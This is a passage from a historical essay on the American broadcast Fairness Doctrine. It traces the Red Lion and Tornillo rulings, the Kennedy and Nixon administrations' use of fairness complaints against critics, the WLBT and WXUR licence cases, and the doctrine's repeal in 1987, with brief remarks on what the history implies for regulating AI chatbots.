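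The broadcasters claimed the same freedom as a newspaper publisher, who could print what he liked and ignore his critics. Justice White replied that the rights of viewers and listeners were "paramount". He held that the First Amendment protected their access to a range of ideas but not "unlimited private censorship" in a medium closed to most people. The scarcity of frequencies had justified refusing a licence in 1943, and now it allowed the government to present a rule about programmes as a service to free speech. But listeners could do little with this right on their own, because the FCC received their complaints and decided whether to act on them.

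The broadcasters' most practical argument was that the rules would defeat their own purpose, because stations would stop airing controversy if it meant giving free time to people they disliked. White agreed that this would be a serious matter, but called the danger "at best speculative". He noted that the networks had covered controversial issues before and did not say they would stop, and he quoted a recent promise by the president of CBS to continue. If experience showed that the doctrine reduced the volume and quality of coverage, there would be "time enough to reconsider the constitutional implications". The ruling thus depended in part on a factual claim that later evidence might disprove.

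White's second answer was that if stations became timid, the FCC could insist that they give public issues adequate attention. This would address their silence, but it would also give officials more say over programming, which was what had made the stations nervous.

The opinion also left open what would happen if the FCC stopped a station from carrying a programme or stating its own views, helped some excluded opinions but not others, or let the official government view dominate the air. The FCC had done none of these things, which White said would raise "more serious First Amendment issues". He did not treat scarcity as permanent, but he found that channels were still scarce. In the ten largest television markets, stations or applicants had claimed all 40 commercial channels in the very high frequency (VHF) band and 44 of the 45 in the less popular ultra high frequency (UHF) band. In the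 hundred largest markets, 84 of the 297 UHF channels were still free. White added that established stations owed their audiences and network contracts partly to the government's original choice of them, so a few vacant channels did not end the case for regulation.

### Editorial advertisements

*Red Lion* seemed to help people who wanted to speak on the air. In January 1970 Business Executives' Move for Vietnam Peace complained that WTOP in Washington would not sell it time for one-minute messages about the war. In May the Democratic National Committee asked the FCC to rule that broadcasters could not have a general policy of refusing to sell time to responsible groups for comment on public issues. The FCC declined, but an appeals court held, by two votes to one, that a station that sold time for ordinary commercials could not ban editorial ones. It told the FCC to write rules on which messages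 stations must accept, and how many.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Democratic National Committee* (1973). It held that listeners' right to be informed did not give any particular group a right to airtime. Congress had considered requiring broadcasters to carry anyone's message, as a telephone company does, but had refused. The Court reasoned that a right to buy airtime would favour the wealthy. CBS had defended its policy on the same ground, arguing, according to the Court's transcript, that wealthy partisans could otherwise crowd out balanced coverage. The majority also feared that the FCC would have to decide case by case who should be heard and when.

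The future justice Antonin Scalia, then a lawyer in the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy, had reached a similar view two years earlier in a memo about the appeals court's decision, which survives in the *Fairness Doctrine* file. He called the decision "a leap towards more pervasive bureaucratic content control" and thought it worse than the Fairness Doctrine, because officials would have to look at a group's identity and the content of its message, whereas the doctrine required them to look only at issues. He was right that a duty to sell time would need rules against domination by a few groups. But he understated how much the doctrine involved officials in content, since the FCC could not identify an issue without looking at what stations had aired.

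### The same duty for a newspaper

Florida had a law for newspapers much like the personal attack rule. If a paper attacked a candidate's character or official record, the candidate could demand space for a reply. The paper had to print the reply free, in the same kind of type and as prominently as the original, up to the same length. Refusal was a crime. In September 1972 the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, and reminded readers that he had led an illegal strike. It declined to print his replies, and he sued.

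The U.S. Supreme Court set out the case for a right of reply, as Tornillo's supporters argued it, at length in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). In 1791, when the First Amendment took effect, a printer needed little money to start a paper. By the 1970s chains owned nearly half of American dailies, and only 4 per cent of large cities had effective newspaper competition, so someone attacked by the only local paper could hardly start another.

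The Court ruled unanimously for the *Herald*. It held that an order to print something is as much a command as an order to leave it out. A reply costs money to typeset and takes space from other articles, and editors who face that penalty might decide that "the safe course is to avoid controversy". Requiring a reply would be unconstitutional even if printing it cost nothing, because choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job.

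The 1974 opinion in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* did not mention *Red Lion*. The Court had no more evidence in 1974 that a right of reply would make editors avoid controversy than it had in 1969 about broadcasters, yet it called the danger speculative in *Red Lion* and relied on it in *Tornillo*. The danger was probably greater in broadcasting, because a station must renew its licence and cannot add an hour to the day the way a newspaper can, within limits, add a page. Justice White, who had written *Red Lion*, joined the *Tornillo* decision and wrote separately that society must accept the risk of incomplete debate in the press. Only the government's part in deciding who could broadcast could separate the two cases, since the Court did not accept a shortage of newspapers caused by high costs as grounds for a right of reply. This makes *Red Lion* harder to apply to AI, where cost also keeps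 most people from building a frontier model.

### The case for a duty to balance

Some supporters of the doctrine did not want to control opinion. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, opened *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975) with a remark by Judge Skelly Wright, one of the two appeals judges who had voted for editorial advertisements. Wright said that everyone in the debate claimed to be the First Amendment's real protector, and that the answers were not easy.

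The best argument for the doctrine is that a station owner, unlike an ordinary speaker, had a frequency that the government gave him and used the law to keep everyone else off. When WGCB refused Cook, he could not legally set up a transmitter and answer on the same frequency. Making the station share therefore corrected an advantage the government had created. Public ownership of the airwaves supported the same conclusion, and FCC Commissioner Susan Ness later defended the personal attack and political editorial rules as a limited right of access to the public airwaves.

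The doctrine's defenders could also say that it added speech without removing any. Robert Shuler's church lost its station in 1931 because of what he had said on it, but the FCC's order took nothing from Hargis, and WGCB could have carried the same talk again as long as it let Cook answer. In *Red Lion*, White quoted John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear arguments from those "who actually believe them", not just in a summary by the opposing side. The dispute over WTOP also shows some sign of a benefit. The station justified its refusal to sell time to the anti-war group by showing that it had often broadcast critics of the war, and the doctrine had given it a reason to broadcast them.

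The claim about adding speech is weaker than it looks, because a reply takes the place of another programme, and a station can avoid having to air one by not airing the first speaker. White left open the factual question of whether many stations did so.

### Who decided what was controversial

In 1949, the FCC used an example to answer the fear that it would have to take sides. If a station let only supporters of a bill before Congress speak about it, an official could see that the station had excluded the opponents without forming any opinion of the bill. For disputes of that kind, the duty to balance was neutral between opinions, although it was still content-based. But the example had a clearly defined issue, agreement that it was controversial, and two known sides, and many real cases had none of these.

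Advertising shows how much depended on the first choice. After the cigarette ruling, environmental groups asked for time to answer commercials for high-octane petrol and large cars, which polluted the air. The FCC said that cigarettes were unique, and in 1971 an appeals court disagreed. That year the FCC itself found that commercials for Esso, the oil company, raised the issue of the Alaska pipeline without mentioning it, though it held that NBC had covered the other side adequately. But when an Ohio station stopped carrying a union's messages about a strike at a department store and went on advertising the store, the FCC found no controversial issue in the store's advertisements. A court ordered it to reconsider, and it reached the same result. In 1974 it abandoned this line of reasoning and limited the doctrine to advertisements that discussed public issues in an "obvious and meaningful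 way". Each of these decisions settled whether a group had any claim to time on the air. None of them shows the FCC favouring a party, but the legal phrase "controversial issue of public importance" plainly did not determine the outcomes.

Officials could also agree that a subject was controversial but disagree about what the subject was. NBC made a documentary called *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, about people who had lost out under private pension plans. Accuracy in Media, a conservative pressure group, complained that it was one-sided. NBC said that the programme was about some problems in some plans, and that it treated these fairly. The FCC accepted that this description was reasonable but ruled that the programme had presented one side of a larger subject, the performance of private pensions in general. The D.C. Circuit sided with NBC in *National Broadcasting Company, Inc. v. Federal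 Communications Commission* (1975), holding that the FCC had to accept a station's account of its subject if that account was reasonable.

The FCC's deference to stations' judgment was the doctrine's main protection against official bias. It also limited what the doctrine could do for listeners, because a station could often define its subject so narrowly that its coverage counted as fair.

The complaint behind the 1979 ruling on procedure shows what a looser approach would have involved. The American Security Council Education Foundation transcribed the *CBS Evening News* reports on defence and foreign policy for 1972 and sorted their sentences by viewpoint. It classed 3.54 per cent as expressing the view that threats to American security were more serious than the government believed, or that the country should do more about them. It classed 34.63 per cent as expressing the view that the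 government's position was about right, and 61.83 per cent as expressing the view that the threats were less serious or the effort too great. The foundation asked the FCC to make CBS air more of the first view.

These precise figures depended on the foundation's choice of categories. It had combined arms control, the Vietnam War, amnesty for draft evaders and President Nixon's visit to China into one issue called national security, and treated the government's own position as the middle. Anyone who scores a chatbot for political balance has to make similar choices. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's dismissal of the complaint by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that a view on amnesty neither supports nor contradicts a view on arms control, so nobody could say what would count as balance between them. Had the FCC accepted the foundation's definition of the issue, CBS might have had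 to review a year or more of its news to defend itself, without any official having to express an opinion about defence.

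## How presidents and parties used broadcast rules, 1961–1973

A station might have to spend time and money on a complaint even if the FCC dismissed it. By 1963 people around President Kennedy had noticed this, and over the next ten years allies of presidents from both parties tried to use broadcast regulation against their critics.

### The Kennedy administration and right-wing radio

Kennedy's critics on the radio were mostly conservative commentators who bought time on small independent stations. When the networks turned to television in the 1950s, these stations needed cash and sold airtime to speakers the networks would have avoided. The best-known commentator was Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist preacher from New Jersey. The historian Paul Matzko reports in the Cato Institute's *How JFK Censored Right-Wing Radio* that McIntire's programme grew from two stations in 1957 to more than 475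 in 1964, with an estimated 20 million listeners a week. Kennedy had won the 1960 election narrowly and expected to run again in 1964.

In 1961 Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, asked the leaders of the car workers' union for ideas about these broadcasters. Walter Reuther and his brothers Roy and Victor replied with a 24-page memorandum. They suggested that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audit the broadcasters, many of whom relied on tax-exempt donations, and that the FCC enforce the fairness rules against stations that carried their programmes. According to Matzko, the attorney general's office then sent the IRS a list of 18 conservative groups and programmes to check, including oil millionaire H. L. Hunt's *Life Line*. Several programmes lost their tax exemption.

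There is unusually direct evidence of Kennedy's own involvement. In August 1963 an Oval Office recorder picked him up telling an adviser, Myer Feldman, that the FCC "ought to be able to do something about Life Line". Feldman replied that it was "going into it". Kennedy also told his new FCC chairman, William Henry, that it was important to keep stations fair. The remark to Henry is ambiguous, since fairness was official policy, but the remark to Feldman named a programme Kennedy disliked.

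The administration's supporters first made large-scale use of the fairness rules that summer, when Kennedy wanted the Senate to ratify a nuclear test-ban treaty with the Soviet Union. At his request, they formed a citizens' committee with a Republican chairman. Norman Cousins, a magazine publisher, gave it $400,000, and Friendly reports that $50,000 of this was for answering radio attacks. Almost every time McIntire or Billy James Hargis denounced the treaty, the committee wrote to demand reply time. Matzko says one of its complaints led to the Cullman ruling on free reply time. The Senate ratified the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The margin was so far above the required two-thirds that the letters may have made no difference, but the organisers considered them a success.

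On 17 October 1963, Kennedy's aide Kenneth O'Donnell called Wayne Phillips, a government publicist, to the White House. As Phillips remembered it, O'Donnell asked him to find out whether the Fairness Doctrine "could be used to provide support for the President's programs".

### The Democratic National Committee's letters

Phillips joined the staff of the Democratic National Committee in January 1964, after Kennedy's assassination. He had been recording right-wing broadcasts in his basement, and the committee now paid about $10,000 for a proper listening post. It wrote to every station it knew carried the programmes, warning that it would claim airtime if the broadcasts attacked Democratic candidates. Martin Firestone, a lawyer who had worked at the FCC, advised it on the rules. After the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater in July, the committee also set up a supposedly non-partisan group,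 the National Council for Civic Responsibility, and secretly gave it its first $25,000. The council's chairman told reporters it had nothing to do with the election.

Bill Ruder, whose public relations firm worked on the campaign, later told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they decided that it cost too much to continue. Firestone told the committee in a report that this might work because most of the stations were small, rural and short of money. If the demands went on all year, he wrote, the stations would find the programmes "bothersome and burdensome" and start to drop them. Phillips wrote that the free time mattered less than the effect in "inhibiting the political activity" of the broadcasters.

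The results are harder to establish. Friendly, drawing on a summary by Firestone, gives 1,035 letters and 1,678 hours of free time. Matzko, drawing on Phillips's report after the election, gives about 1,700 free broadcasts. Firestone and Phillips were both reporting their own success to the party. The two totals are so close that they are probably the same count with different units, and broadcasts seem more likely than hours. A total of 1,678 hours would mean more than an hour and a half of airtime per letter, although a typical programme lasted fifteen minutes and some replies only three. If there were 1,678 broadcasts of fifteen minutes each, the total would have been about 420 hours.

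The campaign also helped bring about the *Red Lion* case. Before Fred Cook's book about Goldwater appeared, the Democratic National Committee promised to buy 50,000 copies, and it eventually ordered 72,000. Phillips supplied much of the research for Cook's article "Hate Clubs of the Air", which appeared in *The Nation* in May 1964 and suggested that liberals demand free time under the fairness rules. Friendly says the article was Phillips's idea. The magazine's editor denied this in print, though Friendly says the editor had twice told him so. After Hargis attacked Cook on the air, the committee gave Cook a list of the stations that usually carried Hargis, helped him word his demand and copied the tape of his reply. Cook wrote to about 200 stations, and WGCB in Red Lion was one of those that refused.

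Hargis had attacked Cook, and the rule gave anyone attacked a right to reply, even if someone else helped with the paperwork. But a private citizen without a party's monitors and mailing list could hardly have pursued 200 stations at once. The FCC did not know about the committee's part in Cook's article when it ruled for him, and Friendly did not publish the story until 1975, six years after the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order.

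### What happened to the programmes

Conservative radio shrank, though the exact figures are uncertain. Matzko reports that McIntire's programme fell from 398 stations in 1965 to 183 in 1967, and that nearly every other conservative programme lost between a third and a half of its stations. Patheos' *When the National Council of Churches Went to War* puts every major conservative broadcaster on only a few dozen stations by the early 1970s, but McIntire told Friendly a few years later that he still had a couple of hundred.

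The reason the programmes shrank is less clear. The Democratic campaign stopped after Lyndon Johnson's landslide in November 1964, before most of the losses. The National Council of Churches then ran its own campaign for several years, and in 1967 the FCC wrote the personal attack rules, which exposed stations to fines. In *What's Fair on the Air?*, a history of four of these broadcasters, Hendershot (2011) blames the IRS and the Fairness Doctrine, but also the rise of a more effective conservative movement that left them behind.

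Letters from stations to McIntire are the best evidence that the rules had some effect. WRIB in Providence, Rhode Island, told him to stop naming people on the air, because failing to notify any of them could mean a $1,000 fine. A Tallahassee station dropped him because it was "afraid to do anything to offend the FCC". Managers who were tired of McIntire for other reasons could have used the FCC as an excuse, so the letters don't show how many stations would have kept him without the rules. Matzko calls the administration's effort one of the most successful censorship campaigns in American history. The records and confessions establish that the administration attempted censorship, but nobody can say how much of the decline it caused.

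### WLBT and the case for examining programmes

The best argument for letting officials look at what a station broadcasts is the case of WLBT, one of two television stations in Jackson, Mississippi. About 45 per cent of its audience was black. In 1955 it cut off an NBC interview with Thurgood Marshall, the civil rights lawyer and future U.S. Supreme Court justice, and showed a slide that read "Sorry, cable trouble from New York". The manager, Fred Beard, later said that a newspaper had misquoted him about the slide, but he confirmed that he had cut Marshall off. In 1957 the station aired a discussion of school integration in which every speaker was a segregationist. It refused time to Medgar Evers of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), saying that the programme was a report by elected officials and therefore not controversial. Black children never appeared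 on its children's programmes.

After a gunman killed Medgar Evers in June 1963, Everett Parker, a minister with the United Church of Christ in New York, decided to challenge WLBT's licence. Volunteers from a white college in Jackson monitored the station's broadcasts for a week in March 1964. Two black Mississippians, Aaron Henry and the Reverend Robert L. T. Smith, joined the petition at some risk to their lives. The FCC ruled that the petitioners had no right to take part in the renewal proceeding, because listeners suffered neither financial loss nor electrical interference. It accepted that the complaint raised serious questions, but renewed the licence for a year without a hearing, on condition that WLBT obeyed the Fairness Doctrine and stopped discriminating.

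An appeals court reversed this in 1966. *Administrative Law-Community Representatives Have Standing To Challenge FCC License Renewal*, a 1967 note in the *Michigan Law Review*, summarises the ruling as holding that responsible representatives of the audience could take part and that the FCC had not justified a renewal without a hearing. Judge Warren Burger, the future chief justice, compared the FCC's plan to setting the wolf to guard the sheep because no other guard was available. The FCC held a hearing and in 1968 renewed the licence for a full three years because, it said, the challengers had failed to prove their charges. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the renewal itself in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969) and told the FCC to invite new applicants. The opinion was Burger's last before he joined the Supreme Court.

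The station's owner lost the licence in June 1971, seven years after the petition. An interim company with an integrated board took over and hired a black general manager and a black anchorman for the six o'clock news. The station's audience stayed larger than its competitor's. Supporters of content review can fairly point to this result, but the FCC had twice reviewed the station's content and let the owner keep the licence. The owner lost it only after the United Church of Christ spent $240,000 on litigation and three judges ruled against the FCC.

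### WXUR and Judge Bazelon's dissent

In 1964 WVCH, a station near Philadelphia, dropped McIntire's programme. He said its Washington lawyers had advised this because of trouble with the FCC. The seminary whose board he headed then agreed to buy WXUR in the nearby suburb of Media. Judge Tamm recounted these events in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972). Some fifteen groups, including the NAACP, Jewish organisations and several church councils, opposed the sale. They said McIntire's attacks on other faiths and on politicians helped create "a climate of fear, prejudice and distrust of democratic institutions". A court had used very similar words about Robert Shuler's sermons in 1932.

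The FCC replied that it could not choose applicants by their views, and approved the sale in March 1965. It relied on written promises that WXUR would obey the Fairness Doctrine and broadcast *Interfaith Forum*, a weekly discussion between people of different religions. Within nine days of taking over, the new managers added seven political programmes that were not in the schedule they had shown the FCC, mostly in place of entertainment. The host of a daily phone-in cut off callers who disagreed with him and agreed on air with one who blamed Jews for obscene mail. The managers removed him in November, a day after the borough council complained. *Interfaith Forum* first aired nine days later and was mostly seminary staff interviewing their students and colleagues.

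Nineteen parties opposed the renewal of WXUR's licence in 1966. The hearing produced a record of nearly 8,000 pages, and the examiner recommended that the station keep its licence. In July 1970 the FCC's commissioners overruled him on three grounds: WXUR had not balanced its coverage, had not notified people it attacked and had misled the FCC about its programmes. The evidence that its coverage was unbalanced came mainly from about two weeks of monitored broadcasts, in which the station gave one side of many issues and an opposing view on only one. WXUR pointed to opposing views that it had aired at other times. The FCC answered that the station would also have to show how often it had aired its own views at those times, but WXUR had not kept the records to do so. Judge David Bazelon traced this burden of proof to the WLBT decision of 1969.

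All three appeals judges upheld the FCC in September 1972. Tamm accepted all of the FCC's grounds, while Skelly Wright and Bazelon relied only on the deception. Bazelon changed his mind and dissented in November. He wrote that the FCC had gone after gnats with a sledgehammer, using a doctrine meant to give listeners more views to remove a station that aired many. He also thought that WXUR could not have obeyed without saying less, because a station with a small staff could not catalogue every issue raised on the air, and the more opinions it broadcast, the more replies it owed. He considered scarcity a poor justification for regulation by then, since the country had 7,458 commercial broadcasting stations and only 1,749 daily newspapers.

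Wright replied for the majority that the judgment rested on deception alone, and that the government may cancel a licence obtained by deception as anyone may cancel such a contract. The principle is sound, and WXUR's managers had plainly hidden their plans. But Tamm himself thought they had done so because they feared the truth would cost them the licence, and Bazelon doubted how far the FCC could question applicants about their programme plans. A ban on lying to a licensor is neutral between opinions, but once the licensor asks what an applicant plans to broadcast, the ban can fall hardest on people with unpopular views. Bazelon wanted the FCC to reconsider the case, but he did not vote to give WXUR its licence back.

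The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear WXUR's appeal, and the station closed on 5 July 1973. McIntire briefly broadcast from a ship off New Jersey until a court order stopped him. He blamed President Nixon, whose policies on Vietnam and China he had attacked. Friendly found no support for this claim, and the FCC chairman, Dean Burch, denied that the White House had ever discussed the case with him. Burch had run Goldwater's campaign in 1964, so his vote against WXUR is some evidence that party loyalty did not decide the case. Thornton writes in *The Liberal Bias Boogeyman* that fellow clergymen led the campaign against the station.

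WLBT and WXUR both broadcast hostile material about minorities and misled the FCC, and the challengers in both cases relied on a short period of monitoring. But WLBT also stopped its audience from hearing other people, including speakers on the network it carried, and gave viewers a false reason for doing so. Jackson's only other television station was nearly as hostile to black viewers, whereas people around Philadelphia could choose among many radio stations. WLBT also kept nearly half of its public off its programmes because of their race, which an official could establish by counting who appeared, without taking a position on segregation.

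A rule against racial exclusion would therefore have dealt with much of WLBT's conduct and left WXUR's sermons alone. It would not have covered WLBT's refusal to let Evers reply, which an official could judge only by looking at what the station had aired about integration. Bazelon wrote that WXUR had never refused its facilities to opponents, but the station was less open than this suggests, given how its phone-in host treated them. The remedies also differed, since Jackson kept its channel under a new operator while WXUR's licence was still unused almost three years after the station closed.

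### Nixon and the networks

Nixon's White House relied more on talking to the networks than on formal complaints. According to Reason, his aide Charles Colson visited the heads of all three in 1969 and 1970 to remind them how much they depended on the government and that the White House was reviewing their coverage. In a memo to H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, Colson reported that they were "almost apologetic" and that "ABC will do anything we want". Like Phillips's figures in 1964, the memo was a subordinate's account of his own success, and it does not show that the news changed. Colson did not need to threaten licences explicitly, because the networks owned stations that needed renewals, as did their affiliates. When Nixon met ABC's executives, he asked Colson in front of them to work with Burch on policy for cable television, which competed with their stations.

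The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 514-18* (1971), a log of a White House tape from that June, lists network bias and a meeting with NBC executives among the subjects Nixon discussed with Colson. On 15 September 1972, as the *Washington Post* pursued the Watergate story, Nixon was taped telling aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" when its television licences came up for renewal. Around the new year, groups that included Nixon supporters challenged the renewal of the *Post*'s two Florida stations, in Miami and Jacksonville. The company kept both licences after an expensive defence. The September tape proves that Nixon wanted the paper to have trouble, but not that the White House organised the challengers, who also stood to gain a valuable licence if they won.

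Clay Whitehead, who directed the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy, publicly linked news to licence renewal. In a speech in Indianapolis in December 1972, he accused television newsmen of "ideological plugola", meaning that they used the air to sell their own political views. Time's *Restrained Freedom* reported that the speech ended a truce between the administration and the networks that had followed Nixon's re-election. Firing Line's *The White House and the Media* (1973) questioned him about another phrase, "elitist gossip".

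Whitehead said in the speech that local station managers who did nothing about bias in network news should be held accountable when their licences came up for renewal. He also offered them a bill that would lengthen their licences from three years to five. Together, these proposals would have given stations more security and a reason to press the networks on the government's behalf. A year earlier Antonin Scalia, a lawyer in the same office, had warned against giving officials more control over content. Whitehead (1973), in *Remarks of Clay T. Whitehead*, told Indiana broadcasters that critics had to see his speech in the context of ten years of regulatory and court decisions. He had a point, since Democrats and judges had created most of the regulatory system he was using.

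### The cost of answering

Defenders of the Fairness Doctrine could argue that the FCC seldom did much with it. In 1965, when the country had some 8,500 licensed stations, the FCC received about 357 complaints and asked for more information on 169 of them. In fiscal year 1973 it followed up only 4 per cent of some 2,400 complaints. A follow-up was only a request for an explanation, so the FCC upheld even fewer. WXUR was the only station ever to lose its licence with a breach of the doctrine among the FCC's reasons. The Cato Institute gives a figure of more than 60,000 fairness complaints for 1970 alone, but that probably includes many letters that never became formal complaints.

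Critics answered that an inquiry cost a station money whether or not it won. WGCB charged $7.50 for the 15 minutes in which Hargis attacked Cook, and the legal dispute over the broadcast cost more than $250,000. The station took in less than $90,000 a year and survived the case only because supporters and the broadcasters' trade association helped to pay. Networks could afford lawyers, but they worried too. Richard Salant of CBS complained in 1957 that officials and private groups demanded line-by-line accounts of any controversial broadcast, and that a broadcaster who lost his licence could no longer broadcast. Harry Kalven, a law professor, read CBS's complete file of FCC complaints from 1960 to 1964 and called the practice "regulation by dossier". He argued that the FCC's control looked wider than its formal rulings suggested, because it also acted through letters that the public never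 saw and stations could not easily challenge in court.

According to Reason, Burch himself called this "regulation by raised eyebrow". Such pressure leaves few records, so we cannot judge its strength from the low number of rulings against stations. The replies to Cook suggest that plenty of stations were not easily frightened. Fewer than 50 of the 200 he wrote to offered him free time. One in Florida offered him time for $5, and one in Arizona told him, wrongly, that no FCC rule required a station to give time away.

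## Why the Fairness Doctrine ended, 1984–2011

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine in *Red Lion* by relying on two facts that could change: there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, and nobody had shown that the doctrine made stations avoid controversy. The FCC had told the justices that it had no evidence of such an effect, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1989). By the mid-1980s the FCC had changed its mind on both points.

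In *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, Congress's ban on editorials by public stations that took federal grants. In a footnote, the majority acknowledged the argument that cable and satellite television had made spectrum scarcity obsolete, but said it would not reconsider its approach "without some signal from Congress or the FCC" that technology had advanced far enough to warrant it. The FCC, under Mark Fowler, a chairman appointed by President Reagan, had already opened an inquiry into the Fairness Doctrine in May 1984.

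### The 1985 report

The FCC received more than a hundred written comments, held two days of hearings and published its report in 1985. It concluded that the doctrine no longer served the public interest, partly because audiences had many more stations to choose from. Between 1972 and 1984, the share of households with a television that could receive at least five stations over the air rose from 83 to 96 per cent, and the share that could receive nine or more rose from 21 to 64 per cent. The number of radio stations had grown by 30 per cent since 1974, and the number of FM stations by 60 per cent.

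Critics objected that the FCC's national totals hid local shortages and that some new outlets hardly mattered. A bigger problem is that the FCC had counted the outlets audiences could receive, while the scarcity argument in *Red Lion* compared the number of frequencies with the number of people who wanted one. The FCC's figures were good evidence that viewers needed the doctrine less, but they did not show that everyone who wanted a television channel could now have one.

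The FCC's other main finding was that the doctrine discouraged the programmes it was supposed to produce. A station could satisfy the duty to cover controversial issues with a few programmes, and each further one exposed it to legal bills, bad publicity, demands for free reply time and trouble renewing its licence. Stations therefore had reason to broadcast the minimum. The FCC added that stations had to air opposing views only if they were "major" or "significant", so officials had to judge which views were important enough.

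The FCC later counted more than 60 reported instances of stations holding back. Of these, 45 came from the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade association. Some described general caution rather than a particular programme. The manager of two stations in Durango, Colorado, said the doctrine made them "think twice" about controversial subjects. Markwordt's *More Folly Than Fairness* quotes the CBS anchorman Dan Rather, who remembered newsroom conversations about what the FCC would think of a report. Rather had worked at a radio station owned by the *Houston Chronicle*, and he said the newspaper's own journalists had no such worry.

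Advertising provided better evidence, because it showed what stations did. The Public Media Center, which supported the doctrine, described how an anti-nuclear coalition warned stations that it would demand free reply time if they sold advertisements on the issue. More than two-thirds refused to sell them. Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, describe a similar case in a Californian referendum on recycling bottles, when campaigners wired 500 stations and two-thirds turned down the drinks industry's advertisements. Both accounts rely on the same page of the FCC's report, so they may describe a single episode. The coalition had also invited stations to refuse the advertisements, and some may have had other reasons for doing so. But a group that wanted to keep the other side off the air could evidently use the doctrine to do it.

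Black Citizens for Fair Media, a group that defended the doctrine, dismissed 33 of the trade association's examples. In its view, nine expressed only hostility to the rule, and eleven described a complaint that had changed nothing. The FCC never answered this analysis directly. The United Church of Christ, which had won the case against WLBT in Mississippi, correctly objected that the examples were anecdotes, not a proper sample. But a proper study would have been hard to design, because the doctrine had covered every station since 1949, leaving none for comparison.

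The FCC kept enforcing the doctrine after condemning it, because many members of Congress wanted to keep it and the FCC was not sure it had the power to stop. Congress might have made the doctrine law in 1959.

### Teletext and the 1959 amendment

A case about teletext settled whether the FCC had the power to drop the doctrine. Teletext used a spare part of the broadcast signal to put pages of news, sport and weather on television screens. The FCC had exempted it from the doctrine, and two advocacy groups sued, arguing that the doctrine was binding law because Congress had referred to it when it amended the equal-time rule in 1959.

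Judge Robert Bork, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), rejected the argument that the amendment had made the doctrine a statutory requirement. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the same court, joined him, and a third judge dissented. The amendment preserved an obligation imposed on broadcasters "under this Act". Bork took "under" to mean that the FCC had created the obligation using powers Congress gave it, whereas Congress itself would have created an obligation imposed "by" the Act. This reading depended on one preposition, and the Department of Justice later gave a stronger reason. The sentence mentions only news programmes, and Congress would hardly have made the doctrine permanent for news while leaving it optional for editorials and advertisements.

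Bork also repeated Coase's objection to the scarcity argument and added that a newspaper needs the government's streets as much as a station needs the government's frequencies. He called the line between print and broadcasting "a distinction without a difference". But *Red Lion* bound him, so he ruled that the First Amendment gave teletext no more protection than any other broadcast.

### The nuclear plant advertisements and Reagan's veto

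The case that ended the doctrine began in the summer of 1982, when WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements calling the Nine Mile II nuclear plant a "sound investment for New York". The Syracuse Peace Council complained that the station had not aired the other side. In 1984 the FCC agreed and gave the station's owner, the Meredith Corporation, 20 days to say how it would make up for this.

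Meredith replied that the doctrine was unconstitutional. The FCC by then had serious doubts too, but it refused to rule on the question and left it to Congress and the courts. In January 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency could not ignore a constitutional objection to a policy it had made itself. The FCC had to either answer Meredith's objection or drop the doctrine as contrary to the public interest.

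Congress tried to prevent this by passing a bill that would have written the doctrine into statute, but Reagan vetoed it in June. The FCC's commissioners, under Fowler's successor Dennis Patrick, ended the doctrine by a unanimous vote in August, when they dismissed the complaint against Meredith. Myerson (2023), in *Fairness Deregulated*, an undergraduate history thesis, says that Reagan abolished the doctrine, but his veto only stopped Congress from making it permanent.

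The FCC commissioners held that the Fairness Doctrine violated the First Amendment and did not serve the public interest. In the same decision, they wrote that "unscrupulous officials" had used the doctrine to intimidate critics, and that it would now be appropriate for the Supreme Court to reassess *Red Lion*. CEI, a free-market think tank that opposes the FCC's remaining content rules, quotes both passages in *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest*.

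### What the D.C. Circuit upheld in 1989

The Peace Council and other supporters of the doctrine appealed and lost in *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989). The three judges each wrote an opinion, and they agreed on less than the result suggests.

| Judge | End of the duty to air opposing views | End of the duty to cover controversial issues | Did the doctrine violate the First Amendment? |
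|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Upheld as a policy choice | Upheld | Left undecided |
| Wald | Upheld as a policy choice | Would have reversed | Left undecided |
| Starr | Upheld on constitutional grounds | Upheld | Agreed with the FCC on the duty to air opposing views |

American courts avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on another ground. Judge Williams was sure that the FCC would have dropped the doctrine on policy grounds alone, so he asked only whether that choice was "arbitrary or capricious". An agency can pass this lenient test without being right. Williams accepted that a rule that burdens speech will often deter it. *Red Lion* had left open whether the doctrine reduced coverage overall, and Williams wrote of that question, "We are frankly uncertain how anyone could be sure either way."

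Chief Judge Wald thought the FCC had given no good reason to abolish the duty to cover controversial issues, and called the decision "deregulation running riot". The FCC had argued that stations would cover such issues anyway. She thought this might make the duty unnecessary but did not make it harmful, and she suspected that some stations would avoid controversy for fear of upsetting advertisers or the public.

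The FCC had also rejected a compromise from Henry Geller, its former general counsel, who suggested reviewing a station's fairness only at licence renewal and acting only on something like malice. The commissioners replied that stations would be more frightened if every review put their licence at stake.

Supporters then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. Although the FCC had said that *Red Lion* was ripe for reassessment, the government urged the justices not to hear the appeal. It argued that the case raised only narrow questions about the statute, and that committees in both houses of Congress had just approved new bills to restore the doctrine. The Court declined the case in 1990 without ruling on its merits, which left *Red Lion* as good law. The D.C. Circuit had upheld only a policy choice, so a later FCC could in principle have restored the doctrine, if it explained its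 reasons, and cited *Red Lion* in its defence. In 2009 opponents introduced a bill to prevent this, which Markwordt reports had 183 co-sponsors in the House.

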